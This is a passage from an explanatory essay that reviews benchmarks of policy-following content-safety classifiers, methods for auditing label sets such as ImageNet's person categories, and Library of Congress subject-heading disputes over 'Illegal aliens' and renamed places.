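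Zhang and colleagues tested longer policies on 1,000 conversations. The policies averaged 16 to 33 rules, and a model had to name exactly the rules each conversation broke. The first version used separate rules, the second added exceptions and conditions, and the third rewrote everything in an invented vocabulary so a model could not rely on familiar ideas of harm.

| Exactly right | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented vocabulary |
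|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

On policies with exceptions and conditions, gpt-oss-safeguard improved from 2.0 to 42.3 percent when the researchers gave it one rule at a time with the relevant context. It could evidently apply many of the rules but could not keep track of the whole policy. Checking each rule separately takes more computation, and someone has to work out beforehand which exceptions belong to which rule. The invented vocabulary also makes this an extreme test, since real policies mostly use ordinary words.

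### Whether old judgments persist under a new policy

A model given a new policy may still apply the judgments it learned in training. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PolicyShiftGuard* by showing models the same picture under policies that required opposite answers. For example, a policy for medical education may permit a picture of a naked body that a strict family policy forbids.

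Their paired score gives credit only when a model handles such a reversal correctly. Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6 out of 100, and its ordinary accuracy was 51.4 percent, about what a model would get if it ignored the policy and always gave each picture the same answer. The general-purpose models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash also often failed to change their answers, with paired scores of 45.5 and 50.6.

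Song and colleagues then trained a small model on pairs with the same picture but different policies, rewarding it for giving a higher "unsafe" score under the policy that forbade the picture. Its paired score reached 72.1. It was 86.3 percent accurate on policies of the kind it had trained on but 69.9 percent accurate on new ones, where people reached about 90 percent. Training can therefore make a model much more responsive to a policy, though part of what it learns is specific to the policies used in training.

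In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran a similar test with text. They took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so the correct answer became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to follow written policies, gave that answer in 36 percent of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general-purpose model, did so in 64 percent, or 82 percent when it reasoned first.

Another result complicates what looks like strong evidence that judgments learned in training persist. When Li and colleagues deleted the whole policy, the models labeled nearly everything safe. If DynaGuard had relied only on a fixed idea of harm, it should have kept flagging the same conversations. Its accuracy also fell from 81.7 to 74.2 percent when the researchers changed only the order of the rules. DynaGuard seems to react to the presence of a policy without reliably checking which rule applies, and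 it may fall back on judgments learned in training.

Developers can correct some of this without retraining the classifier. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a small add-on that uses a classifier's internal state to predict when its decision will conflict with the user's policy. The add-on brought the decisions of all three tested classifiers closer to the policy on two datasets. It still needs examples labelled under the new policy, and it works best with access to that internal state, which many commercial services do not provide.

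### The case for fixed categories

Fixed categories take less computing power to apply than a written policy, and a classifier trained on them can be more accurate. Ovalle and colleagues built Iris Content Guard, which scores each message on 14 harm categories without taking a policy as input or generating text. On their own benchmark, it reached an F1 of 88.8 percent for requests and 89.0 percent for responses. The gpt-oss-safeguard models and Shieldstral scored more than 10 points lower, even though they received the same policy in writing and used at least twice as much computing power.

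Iris had an advantage because it had trained on more than 60,000 examples labelled under that policy. That advantage is the reason to train a classifier when the policy is stable. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The advantage would shrink if the policy changed and Iris were not retrained.

Numerical scores also let a team choose how many false alarms to accept. When Ovalle and colleagues allowed each model to flag at most 5 percent of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6 percent of the harmful ones, compared with 66.1 percent for the next best model. Even this limit can mean a lot of work. If 1 percent of a million requests were harmful, Iris would catch 7,860 of them but also flag up to 49,500 safe ones, so as few as about one in seven alarms would be correct. Reducing false alarms without missing many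 harmful requests is harder when a model's scores are mostly near 0 or 1.

As with WordNet, stable categories help keep results comparable, but the benefit is smaller here because classifiers with different fixed categories are hard to compare. Ovalle and colleagues therefore left Qwen3Guard, which has its own built-in policy, out of their tests on public benchmarks.

Fixed categories can also make a company more accountable, because outsiders can test each one. At the 5 percent limit, Iris caught 94.9 percent of harmful responses about non-sexual child safety but only 61.1 percent of harmful requests about chemical weapons. A newly written policy has no such test results yet. But a person whose message is blocked can read a written policy and dispute how it was applied, which is harder when the rule exists only in a classifier's training examples. A company that uses written policies could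 get both benefits by keeping every version and testing each one on the same labelled messages.

OpenAI combines the two methods for subjects such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers first pick out messages on the subject, and a slower model checks those messages against a detailed written taxonomy. This saves computing power, but the slower model never receives messages that the first classifier misses. If OpenAI widened the written policy without retraining that classifier, the old categories would still limit which messages the slower model could check under the new policy.

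## How to audit a label set

An audit of a label set examines the categories themselves, unlike a test of a harm filter, which accepts the categories and counts what the filter catches and misses. An auditor can ask six questions, in this order. Is the term demeaning? Is its place in the hierarchy defensible? Can the evidence, such as a photograph, support the label? Do annotators agree when they apply it? Who is missing from the list? What happens when the label is used? This order saves work, because an auditor who removes a slur at the first question doesn't need to check whether annotators agree on whom it fits.

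Yang and colleagues asked two of these questions systematically about ImageNet's person subtree. Reviewers decided whether each of the 2,832 categories was offensive or sensitive, and then other people rated how easily they could picture the categories judged to be neither.

### Is the term demeaning?

Twelve graduate students in the researchers' department, men and women from four countries, did the first round. Each student worked through a spreadsheet that listed every category's words and WordNet definition, but no pictures, and entered 0 for offensive, 1 for sensitive or 2 for safe. Every row started at 0, so a category counted as offensive until a student changed the rating.

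Slurs and profanity were classed as offensive. A sensitive label was one that could offend if applied inappropriately, and the instructions gave "Russian", "Christian", "Woman" and "Transgender" as examples, along with unflattering words such as "thief" and "underling". Students who were unsure had to choose the more cautious answer, to keep doubtful categories off the safe list. They also had to read the definitions, because "lightweight" is unsafe if it means a person of little significance but safe if it means a wrestler in a certain weight class.

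The students marked 1,593 categories, or 56 percent, as unsafe. That total combines offensive and sensitive categories. Separate counts would be more useful, because a slur is a bad label for nearly any classifier, while a sensitive word may suit some uses.

A different dozen reviewers might have judged different categories unsafe. Yang and colleagues cite research by Kristy Beers Fägersten, who found that people's ratings of swear words depended on the surrounding dialogue and on the rater's own gender and race. Yang's team called the remaining 1,239 categories only "temporarily" safe and planned to let visitors to the ImageNet website report more unsafe ones.

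Language models can now do a first reading of such a list cheaply. *An Evaluation of LLMs for Detecting Harmful Computing Terms* (Jacas, Winchester et al., 2025) tested eight models on 64 technical terms, each with an example of its use. Gemini Flash 2.0 and Claude took context into account best, while older models such as BERT struggled to classify terms definitively.

*HALTT* (2026), which traces hateful words through time, reports that language models tend to treat a word that is offensive today as if it had always been an insult. Partly for this reason, and partly because it would have needed too much computing time, *HALTT* rejected a fully automatic judge and had people check the results after each of two steps. The error matters more when judging whether a cataloguer in 1920 meant a label as an insult than when deciding whether the label is acceptable now.

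The amount of human review also varies. *Explain the Flag* (2026) compiled derogatory terms in Greek, English and French. Human experts filtered the Greek list, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 helped filter the other two. Two legal professionals then reviewed every Greek entry but only 10 percent of the English and French ones. A sample that size can show whether the model is usually right, but most individual mistakes will stay on the lists.

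A demeaning term can be explained instead of deleted. *Don't Erase, Inform! Detecting and Contextualizing Harmful Language in Cultural Heritage Collections* (2025) describes a tool that flags offensive terms in museum and archive records and explains their history. Members of marginalized communities helped write its vocabulary. Explaining terms suits a catalogue, which has room for notes and whose readers may need the original wording, but an image classifier that returns a single label has no room for an explanation.

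### Is its place in the hierarchy defensible?

The ImageNet students judged one category at a time and were not told to check the links between categories. Removing "bad person" breaks the chain of links that classified a first offender as a bad person, but other links may still be false.

An auditor can check a link by reading it as a sentence, "every A is a B", and asking people whether it is true. *Automatic Bottom-Up Taxonomy Construction* (2024) did this with a program-built hierarchy of software terms. The judges agreed that 65 percent of the links were correct, while about 18 percent (161 links) were accepted by none of them. Their overall agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.46 out of 1. If people disagree this much about software terms, an auditor should not rely on one person's opinion of a link between kinds of people.

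*LITE* (2025) has a language model score the categories and the links, and compares the scores with ratings from three computer science students. This is a reasonable way to find misplaced links in a large hierarchy, but it would need different judges to find moral claims, such as the one implied by placing "bisexual" under "sensualist".

A false link does more damage when a program draws conclusions from it. Ontologies are hierarchies with formal rules that a program can reason with, and *Bias in ontologies* (Keet, 2021) lists eight sources of bias in them: philosophical assumptions, the ontology's purpose, scientific disagreement, the level of detail, language, social and cultural assumptions, politics or religion, and economic interests. Keet looked for these in three ontologies that separate groups built for COVID-19 data in 2020. All three had social or cultural bias and political or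 religious bias, and none had economic bias.

In the Coronavirus Infectious Disease Ontology (CIDO), "COVID-19 experimental drug in clinical trial" was a kind of "COVID-19 drug", and every COVID-19 drug was a treatment for the disease. Researchers were testing hydroxychloroquine at the time, so a search for COVID-19 drugs would have returned it, although no country had approved it for that use, according to Keet. Neither category name is wrong by itself, and only someone who checked the link between them would notice the error.

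Keet made these judgments alone, and some are more debatable than others. She counts CIDO's label "presumptive positive" as a cultural bias because it could frighten or stigmatize people still waiting for a result, but others may think it merely imprecise. The hydroxychloroquine error is not a matter of opinion, which is a good reason to check hierarchies by working out what follows from them.

### Can the evidence support the label?

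"Epidemiologist" and "policyholder" passed the first round of the ImageNet review because they are not insulting, but a photograph can rarely show that someone is either. In the second round, Yang and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate how easily they could picture each of the 1,239 remaining categories (its "imageability"), from 1 ("very hard") to 5 ("very easy"). The instructions listed "swimmer" and "ballet dancer" as very easy, "liar" and "atheist" as very hard, and "professor" as in between.

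To catch careless workers, the researchers included 20 test categories. Ten, such as "skier", should have received a 5, and ten, such as "agnostic", a 1. They calculated each worker's error as

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - g_i)^2}$$

where *n* is the number of test categories the worker rated, *r_i* is the worker's rating and *g_i* is the expected one. They discarded all the ratings of anyone whose error was 2 or more. A worker who answered 3 every time would be wrong by 2 on every test category and would just fail. One who answered 4 for the easy categories and 2 for the hard ones would have an error of 1 and pass.

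Each category received 8.8 ratings on average. The researchers stopped collecting ratings for a category once the latest three all fell within one standard deviation of the average of the earlier ones. They meant this rule to gather more ratings for categories that people disagreed about, but strong early disagreement can have the opposite effect. If the first two ratings are 1 and 5, their average is 3 and their standard deviation is 2, so any three further ratings satisfy the rule. Collection then stops at five ratings, and the final score can be anything from 1.8 to 4.2.

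The median score was 2.60. After looking through the results, Yang and colleagues recommended against training image models on categories that scored below 4.

| Stage of the review | Categories left | Pictures left |
|---|---|---|
| Whole person subtree | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| After removing unsafe categories | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| After removing those that scored below 4 | 158 | 133,697 |

The review kept about 6 percent of the categories and 11 percent of the pictures. "Cashier" passed with 4.20 and "bookworm" failed with 3.77. With so few ratings per category, one answer can decide whether a category near the threshold passes. With ten raters, for example, "cashier" would have failed if one of them had answered 2 instead of 5. The researchers said others could change the threshold.

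They also found categories their method got wrong. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0 and "sister" 4.6, although a photograph can show at most that someone looks female. The workers may have pictured their own relatives. "Cotter", a Scottish peasant, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36, probably because few workers knew the first word. The low score may still be useful, since people who don't know a word are also more likely to attach it to the wrong pictures.

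The workers rated how easily they could imagine each category, but an image dataset needs labels that people can recognise in a photograph. A daughter, for example, is easy to imagine but hard to recognise. It would be better to ask whether a stranger could tell from one photograph that the label was true. A classifier's accuracy cannot answer this question, because the classifier trained on 143 of these categories also learned to separate many that people could not picture.

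The two rounds also treated gender inconsistently. The students' instructions listed "Woman" as sensitive, yet the imageability round used "male person" as a test category, with 5 as the expected answer.

### Do annotators agree?

Agreement is easy to overestimate. Suppose two people check 100 photographs for "snob", each applies the label to ten, and they give the same answer for 90 of the photographs. If they had chosen their ten at random, they would still have agreed about 82 percent of the time, because both usually answer "no". Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

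$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

*P_o* is the observed agreement and *P_e* is the agreement expected by chance. In this example, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is much less impressive than the observed agreement of 90 percent.

Yang and colleagues give no agreement rate for the twelve students, so readers can't tell which of the 1,593 decisions were close. They do show some disagreement in the imageability ratings, where workers mostly agreed that "nurse" was easy to picture but were divided over "host" and "waltzer", and an average score hides that difference.

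*Essential-Web v1.0* tests its labels for web pages more thoroughly. The language model that labelled the initial pages agreed with two stronger models at an average kappa of 0.74, ranging from 0.88 for the broadest subject labels to 0.52 for a page's technical correctness. A second test checked whether different sets of labels, such as subject and reading level, repeated information. The average overlap was about 0.08 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). A third test checked whether filters could find what users wanted. The mathematics label kept 98.0 percent of the pages from trusted mathematics sites but only 0.5 percent of the whole collection.

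These are good tests of a working label set, but none of them would detect a demeaning category. If someone replaced the name of a religion with a slur after the pages were labeled, every score would stay the same, because agreement, independence and usefulness depend on which pages share a label, not on what the label is called.

People may also agree only because they share blind spots. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven annotators to relabel the pictures used to test classifiers on ImageNet's 1,000 main categories. They found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong, a third of the pictures needed more than one label, and 3.8 percent showed nothing from any category. All seven annotators were European, and the researchers warn that they may have missed cultural nuances of categories such as "abaya", a robe worn by some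 Muslim women.

The annotators wrote a working definition of each category before labelling any pictures, but had to revise the definitions and guidelines as they worked. For instance, they had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun. Volkov and colleagues conclude that nobody can finish such a job in one pass, because annotators discover many of the problems only by labelling. Language models helped. In an earlier case study of difficult pictures where GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators, the annotators accepted its answer or added it to their own about half the time. A model that is right in half of such disputes is valuable for a second opinion, but people should make the final decision.

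### Who is missing?

Reviewers who only read a list of labels can easily overlook missing ones. In COVoc, another of the ontologies Keet examined, the only biological sex was male, so someone indexing research papers could not mark the ones about women. The third, CODO, had a category for infected family members whose only subcategory was infected spouse. A clinic could not have used it to record that a patient had caught the virus from a grandmother at home. An auditor can find such gaps by trying to describe real cases with the list.

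A group can also be missing from the pictures. Yang and colleagues had workers record the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in 100 pictures from each of 139 surviving categories. On average, only 6.2 percent of the labels for skin colour were "dark". The share was much higher for "rapper" (66.4 percent) and "basketball player" (34.5 percent), which fits a stereotype. It was also much higher for "first lady" (51.9 percent), because most of those pictures showed Michelle Obama.

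The researchers did not publish the gender and skin colour labels, because a wrong guess could distress the person pictured. They proposed a website that would balance a category by leaving out pictures of the larger groups. This protects people's privacy but can discard most of the data. If 6 of 100 pictures showed people with dark skin, a set with equal numbers of light, medium and dark skin could have at most 18 pictures. Balancing also cannot add people whom the original search missed.

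### What does the label do in use?

An inoffensive label can still demean someone when a program applies it. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that tags a religious group's wedding clothes as a "costume". A reviewer reading a list of labels would be unlikely to remove "costume", so an auditor also has to check what the program applies it to.

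They distinguish four ways image tags can harm a social group. Tags can demean it, as in that example, or stereotype it, as when a program tags women doctors as nurses. They can erase it, as when a list includes "Bible" but not "Quran" or "Torah". Tags can also reify a group, which means treating its boundaries as natural and fixed. A program that sorts every face into "man" or "woman" does this even when nobody disputes its answers.

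To look for any of these harms, researchers can count problematic tags, compare how often different groups receive a tag, or compare how accurate the tags are for each group. They can also alter one detail of a picture to see whether the tag changes, or study the model's internal features. Katzman and colleagues argue that each method can reveal something about each harm but that none is sufficient alone. An auditor therefore has to say which harm a figure is meant to measure. For example, equal accuracy for men and women would be evidence against stereotyping, but it would not address the objection that the list has only two genders.

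The analysis by Katzman and colleagues also shows why deleting every sensitive label, as the ImageNet review did, is not always right. A program that describes a photograph of suffragists marching as "people, walking, street" avoids guessing anyone's gender but leaves out the point of the picture. Katzman and colleagues suggest that a social media company might remove such tags to avoid insulting people, while the makers of a tool that describes pictures to blind users might keep them. The examples come from many separate studies and do not show how common each harm is, but they do show that a label list approved for one use needs another review before anyone adopts it for a different one.

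### Which faults a better procedure could mend

Luccioni and Crawford examined the 158 remaining person categories and still found serious problems. They object that the review never defined "safe". That objection is only partly fair, because the students had a working definition with examples. But the instructions did not say for whom a label had to be safe, and twelve students could not represent everyone the labels described. Larger and more varied panels that include people from the groups concerned would help, especially if the researchers published the panelists' disagreements.

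Luccioni and Crawford also write that the students judged images, but the students judged only words. Several of the worst remaining problems can be found only by reviewing the pictures. "Sleeper" includes people photographed asleep on trains without their knowledge, "model" includes pornography, and "birth" includes graphic pictures of women in labour.

Other faults need only more careful checking. Two categories are called "captain", one for pilots and one for army officers, and "professor" overlaps with "assistant professor". Some 25,593 pictures from the older version also remain under new labels because they had belonged to more than one category. For instance, "G-string" now contains some pictures from "cover girl". A program could list every picture that had ever been in a rejected category for someone to check.

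Imageability is a harder problem. Luccioni and Crawford argue that Yang and colleagues borrowed it from psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language, because it produced a number, even though it did not fit the task. Yang and colleagues had largely conceded the mismatch in discussing "daughter", and said they chose the measure for its established methods. The surviving categories include "friend" and "stranger", which describe a relation to somebody who may not be in the picture, and Luccioni and Crawford ask, "A stranger to whom?" Reviewers could remove most such labels by asking whether each would still be true if someone else were looking at the photograph.

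They object most deeply to what they call automated essentialism, the belief that a program can tell who someone is from how they look. No rating scale can resolve this, because even a perfect one would only help decide which identities to assign. The objection is strong against "daughter" but weaker against "skier", which may simply describe what a person is doing. Yang and colleagues wonder whether "person interacting with a basketball" would be better than "basketball player". That change would replace a claim about identity with one anyone can check in the picture. It would not help the people asleep on the train, who never agreed to be in the dataset.

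## Changing a library heading: the Library of Congress disputes

An auditor can show that a label is demeaning, but the label stays until someone with authority over the list changes it. The Library of Congress has argued with its critics about such changes for more than fifty years, mostly in public. It publishes the subject heading proposals it considers and explains its refusals, so an outsider can follow a dispute from the first request to the final wording.

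### From a proposal to other libraries' catalogues

Until the second half of the twentieth century, only Library of Congress cataloguers could propose headings. The Library now accepts proposals from other institutions through its Subject Authority Cooperative Program (SACO), and anyone may email a suggestion. A proposal normally starts with a book that the existing headings describe badly. The cataloguer checks the existing list, looks up what other sources call the topic, and drafts a heading with cross-references and citations, which usually need to include sources other than the book itself.

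The Library's Policy, Training, and Cooperative Programs Division, which maintains the list of headings, then publishes the proposal on a monthly "tentative list". Anyone, including members of Congress, can comment by email for about a month. Comments can influence the decision, but nobody outside the Library has a vote. The division then publishes the approved headings and explains its refusals in a Summary of Decisions. It accepts most proposals. The Library's *SACO Proposal Workflow* gives nine to ten weeks as the usual time from receiving a proposal to publishing the approved list.

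After approval, the Library changes the heading's authority record and sends the new version to subscribers. Each library then has to replace the old heading in its record of every book that uses it, often with software. At the National Library of New Zealand, according to Kim Gutchlag in *Proposed changes to Library of Congress Subject Headings*, the software supplier Ex Libris loads the headings into a shared system, and any change automatically appears in all Ex Libris libraries that use them. A few specialists in Washington can therefore rename a topic in a New Zealand catalogue without any librarian there deciding to.

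### Sanford Berman's 225 headings

In 1971 the librarian Sanford Berman, at one time head cataloguer of the Hennepin County Library in Minnesota, published *Prejudices and Antipathies*, a book about the Library of Congress's headings for people. He objected to headings such as "Yellow peril", "Jewish question" and "Mohammedanism", and usually suggested a remedy. He also objected to cross-references that linked "Gipsies" with "Rogues and vagabonds", and lynching with the administration of criminal justice.

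The Library's rule was to use the heading a reader would look under. David Haykin, the head of its subject cataloguing division, had set it out in 1951. Joan Marshall, another critic, replied in 1977 that the Library had imagined this reader as white, Christian, heterosexual and male. Some of Berman's reviewers defended the headings by saying they only reflected the bias of the books. Others thought that relabelling card catalogues was too much work. Seymour Lubetzky called Berman "emotional, bitter and misplaced" for finding politics in a technical question.

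Knowlton (2005), in *Three Decades Since Prejudices and Antipathies*, compared Berman's suggestions with the Library's July 2003 list of headings. Of 225 headings, the Library had changed 88 (39 percent) almost exactly as Berman wanted and 54 (24 percent) in ways that partly met his objection. It had left 80 (36 percent) unchanged. These figures leave three headings unaccounted for.

Berman estimated that the Library had adopted no more than half of his suggestions, which is consistent with Knowlton's figures if partial changes don't count. Even some of the full successes are debatable. Berman had complained that the list singled out "Jewish criminals" and "Negro criminals", and proposed either dropping such headings or adding others beside them. The Library took the second course, adding headings for Catholic, Irish American, Italian American and several other groups of criminals, but Knowlton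 notes that there was still no heading for white criminals.

Some changes took a long time. "Jewish question" lasted until 1984, and "Mixed bloods", a subdivision used for Indigenous peoples of the Americas, until 1991. Changes became easier after the catalogue moved to computers in 1986. The count also doesn't measure how many changes Berman caused. The Library replaced "Negroes" with "Afro-Americans" in 1975 and later with "African Americans", and it would probably have done so without him, since the older words were also going out of use elsewhere.

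Only some of the unchanged headings are evidence of bias. Headings for many Christian topics still lacked the word "Christian", the same fault as in Dewey's religion class. In other cases, the Library accepted the complaint but chose a different solution. Berman wanted more subdivisions under "Woman" to make up for the use of "Man" to mean everyone. The Library instead replaced "Man" with "Human beings", which seems a better solution.

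### "Illegal aliens": the request and the refusal

Berman's library in Hennepin County had replaced the heading "Illegal aliens" with "Undocumented workers" by 1981. The national dispute started at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. According to the Alliance Cataloging Standing Group's *Providing alternative subject headings for controversial Library of Congress subject headings* (2019), Melissa Padilla, a student who had once been an undocumented immigrant, found the heading while doing research in 2013. She felt it treated her parents' choices as crimes.

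*A Path for Moving Forward with Local Changes* (George, Grant and colleagues, 2021) describes how Padilla, Óscar Rubén Cornejo Cásares and other members of a student group then asked Dartmouth's library to drop the term "Illegal aliens". With the librarian John DeSantis, they sent the Library of Congress five proposals in June 2014. The Library rejected them that December. It said that "Illegal aliens" was an "inherently legal heading", that it preferred legal terminology for such headings, and that mixing legal and non-legal concepts would make headings harder to maintain and assign.

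In January 2016 the governing council of the American Library Association (ALA) called the heading "Illegal aliens" dehumanizing and asked for a change. Two months later the Library of Congress reversed its decision to keep the heading. In an announcement reproduced in beSpacific's *Library of Congress to Cancel the Subject Heading "Illegal Aliens"*, the Library explained that people often misunderstood "Aliens" and that "illegal aliens" had become pejorative. It would replace "Aliens" with "Noncitizens", and "Illegal aliens" with "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration" used together. The concern about misunderstanding was justified, because libraries that later cleaned up their records found "Aliens" on books about extraterrestrials.

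The plan affected nearly 100 headings because phrases such as "Children of illegal aliens" also had to change. Rojas, in *Library of Congress to Stop Using Term 'Illegal Aliens'*, put the number of catalogue records to revise at about 6,900.

### Congress intervenes

In April 2016 Representative Diane Black, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the Stopping Partisan Policy at the Library of Congress Act, which would have made the Library keep both old headings. C&RL News' *Administrative action lands Library of Congress in "immigration" imbroglio* (2016) reported that the bill soon had 35 cosponsors, all from the Republican majority. The Federation for American Immigration Reform, which supported the bill, accused the Library of "pandering to pro-amnesty groups".

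The bill never came to a vote, but the House also controls the Library's budget. A subcommittee added an instruction to keep headings that matched the wording of title 8 of the United States Code, which covers immigration and nationality. In May, Senators Ted Cruz and Jeff Sessions and two House members wrote to the acting Librarian of Congress asking him to restore "Illegal aliens". Price (2016) reported in *Library of Congress Releases Page For the Public to Comment* that the Library then published the changes as a tentative list and opened a public survey that would run until 20 July.

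The House passed its budget bill with the instruction included, but the final text, in May 2017, was milder. It directed the Library to publish its procedure for changing headings and to take comments from interested parties, including Congress. The Library was to consider statutes and other legal sources when choosing terms, as well as reference works, websites and the titles of books in its collection. The Library then made no decision for more than four years. When ALA representatives asked for a timetable in June 2019, it declined to give one.

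Both sides claimed to be following established usage. Supporters of the old heading pointed to the wording of federal law. This has a practical advantage, because a lawyer researching a statute is likely to search with its wording. The library associations replied that headings should follow published usage generally, which was changing; the Associated Press, for example, had stopped using "illegal alien". The associations also argued that "illegal" and "alien", when applied to people, had become associated with racism and hostility to immigrants.

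The legal argument is a good reason to make a search for "illegal aliens" find the right books. It is a weaker reason to print the phrase on every record, since a cross-reference can lead lawyers from the statute's wording to any heading. The phrase also appeared in headings with little connection to legal research, such as "Illegal aliens in literature". The obvious replacement, "Undocumented immigrants", had problems too. An ALA working group recommended it in July 2016 and had to make an exception for books about people who were in the country illegally but were not immigrants. Many opponents also regarded "undocumented" as the other side's vocabulary.

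### Libraries act on their own

By November 2019, the Alliance Cataloging Standing Group had counted at least 30 libraries, library systems and consortia that had begun using "Undocumented immigrants" in their own catalogues without waiting for the Library of Congress. An ALA working group received 40 responses to a survey that autumn, but not all came from libraries that had already made the change.

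Their methods differed. Yale and the University of Colorado Boulder added the new term and kept the old one beside it, so that searches for either would work. Bard College replaced the old term. In January 2020 the California State University libraries changed only the words the public sees, not their stored records. This made it easier to accept a later correction from the Library of Congress, but staff still saw the old heading. The State University of New York changed the stored records as well, partly for the sake of its staff. The Orbis Cascade Alliance, a group of 37 institutions, followed the California State method in January 2021.

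Local changes required continuing work because new records kept arriving with the official heading. At some libraries, the software that updates headings changed the local term back. One cataloguer in the Orbis Cascade discussions worried about where such changes would end. The cataloguer had just told a colleague who wanted "Myanmar" that the authorized heading was "Burma". Another preferred to improve the shared list but thought enough local changes might put pressure on the Library of Congress.

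Of the 34 survey respondents who answered a question about reactions, 26 had received only positive comments. These comments came mainly from library staff and administrators, and very few libraries had heard from the public. The respondents had also volunteered to take part, so the survey is better evidence that the change was feasible than that readers wanted it.

Berman thought far too few libraries had acted. In a 2017 interview he blamed a "numbing deference to distant authorities". That criticism is harsh on small libraries, which may have nobody to maintain a second set of headings, but large university systems showed that they could maintain one.

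### The 2021 decision

On 12 November 2021, more than seven years after the Dartmouth proposals, the Library announced that it would replace "Aliens" with "Noncitizens", and "Illegal aliens" with "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration". The Library kept most of the 2016 plan but used "illegal" where the plan had "unauthorized".

The ALA's president, Patricia Wong, welcomed the removal of headings that were "both outdated and dehumanizing", according to American Libraries' *Library of Congress Changes Illegal Aliens Subject Heading* (2021). Senators Ted Cruz and Mike Braun accused the Library of ignoring Congress's instruction to suit a "progressive preference", Price (2021) reported in *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive 'Illegal Aliens' Subject Headings*. Some librarians objected that the change did not go far enough. *Seeking Approval, Confronting Objectivity* (Bailund, Tomaras and colleagues,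 2026) cites criticism that keeping "illegal" still treats undocumented immigrants as criminals, which the critics say is legally inaccurate.

The senators overstated what Congress had required. Under the 2017 text, the Library only had to consider the wording of statutes, along with other listed sources. The librarians' concern about "illegal" is reasonable, but the word now describes an act rather than a person, which addresses much of the original objection.

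The new headings are less precise, however. *Discontinuing Use of the Subject Headings "Aliens" and "Illegal Aliens"*, a notice from the US Government Publishing Office, gives the example of a report on estimating the legal status of foreign-born people. Its single heading, "Illegal aliens", became two, "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration", each with the same subdivisions for the United States and statistics. A reader who wants only such reports now has to search for both headings together, and that search could also return a book that deals separately with lawful residents and border crossings.

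The 2021 decision has lasted so far. In March 2026, Bailund and colleagues described "Illegal aliens" as defunct and criticized the wording of its replacement.

### The Gulf of Mexico and Denali

Less than a month after President Trump's order renaming the Gulf of Mexico and Denali, the Library of Congress's *Tentative Monthly List 12 LCSH 2 (February 13, 2025)* (2025) proposed the new names as subject headings, with comments due by 18 February. Cataloguers received the list only on the 18th, so they had one day to respond.

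*Name Changes for Gulf of Mexico & Mount Denali* (Titangos, 2025) reproduces the exchange that followed. On 19 February the Library replied that it defers to the United States Board on Geographic Names, the federal body that standardizes place names. The ALA's Subject Analysis Committee objected in a letter that the change had no basis in literary warrant, because "Gulf of America" was less than a month old and the existing name had been in use for centuries. The committee also objected that libraries in other countries had no time to comment, although they used the same headings and were under no order to change them.

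The committee's most concrete objection was about the area the new name covers. The order defined "Gulf of America" as the area of the US continental shelf, up to the maritime boundary with Mexico and Cuba, while the old heading covered the whole gulf. A one-for-one replacement was therefore an error, whether or not people liked the new name, because it put books about the Mexican coast under a name that the order did not apply there.

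For Denali, the committee cited the Library's own guidelines on Indigenous headings, which call for consulting the community described and using the name it prefers. As a precedent for resisting political name changes, it noted that the Library had kept "Biafra, Bight of" instead of adopting "Bonny, Bight of". Joyce posted the committee's objection in *SAC response to LCSH Tentative List 2412a, Gulf of Mexico, Mount Denali* (2025) and concluded from the Library's reply that the changes would go ahead anyway. They took effect on 14 March, according to Code4Lib's *On Searching for Library Standards that Align with Library Values* (2026).

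### Lake Ontario becomes "Lake America"

On 27 August 2026 another executive order renamed Lake Ontario "Lake America". The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *NGA updates Lake Ontario to Lake America in official Geographic Names Server* (2026) announced two days later that the government's database of foreign place names had the new name. According to Fox (2026), in *Library of Congress: "POTUS pawns"*, the Library scheduled the proposal to change its heading on 3 September, announced on the 4th that there would be no comment period, and approved the change on the 11th.

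The Library of Congress's *Tentative Monthly List 09 LCSH 2 (September 2026)* (2026) shows how renaming one heading changes related records. "Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)" became "America, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)", and the headings for the lake's region and watershed changed with it. The record for the Golden Horseshoe, a region in Canada, now falls under "America, Lake, Region". The old name remains as a cross-reference, along with earlier ones such as "Lac des Iroquois". The lake's record kept its control number, which lets software recognize it as the same lake.

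The Library cited as its legal basis a July 1947 law that set up a central authority for geographic names, so that federal departments would not each standardize names separately. Matthew Haugen, a rare book cataloguer at Columbia University whom Fox quotes, had already examined the policy behind the 2025 changes. Under the Library's instruction sheet, cataloguers give preference to the board's decisions but also consult other standard authorities, with an exception for New Zealand. The Library also departs from the board's names in other cases, such as using "Great Britain" where the board uses "United Kingdom".

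The Library could reasonably defer to the board, because it is a federal institution and a fixed outside authority saves it from having to take sides over every disputed name. Haugen's examples show that the Library had some discretion, but not that following the board was unusual. The missing comment period is much harder to defend. The 1947 law was in force during all the decades when the Library allowed weeks for comments, and in February 2025, when it allowed a day. Fox's suspicion that the Library feared retribution from the administration is plausible, but she offers no direct evidence of it.

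| Change | Who wanted it | Time for public comment | From first proposal to new heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proposal | Usually a cataloguer | About a month | 9 to 10 weeks |
| "Illegal aliens" | Students and a college library | Two months, in 2016 | Over 7 years |
| Gulf of Mexico and Denali | The president | One day | 29 days |
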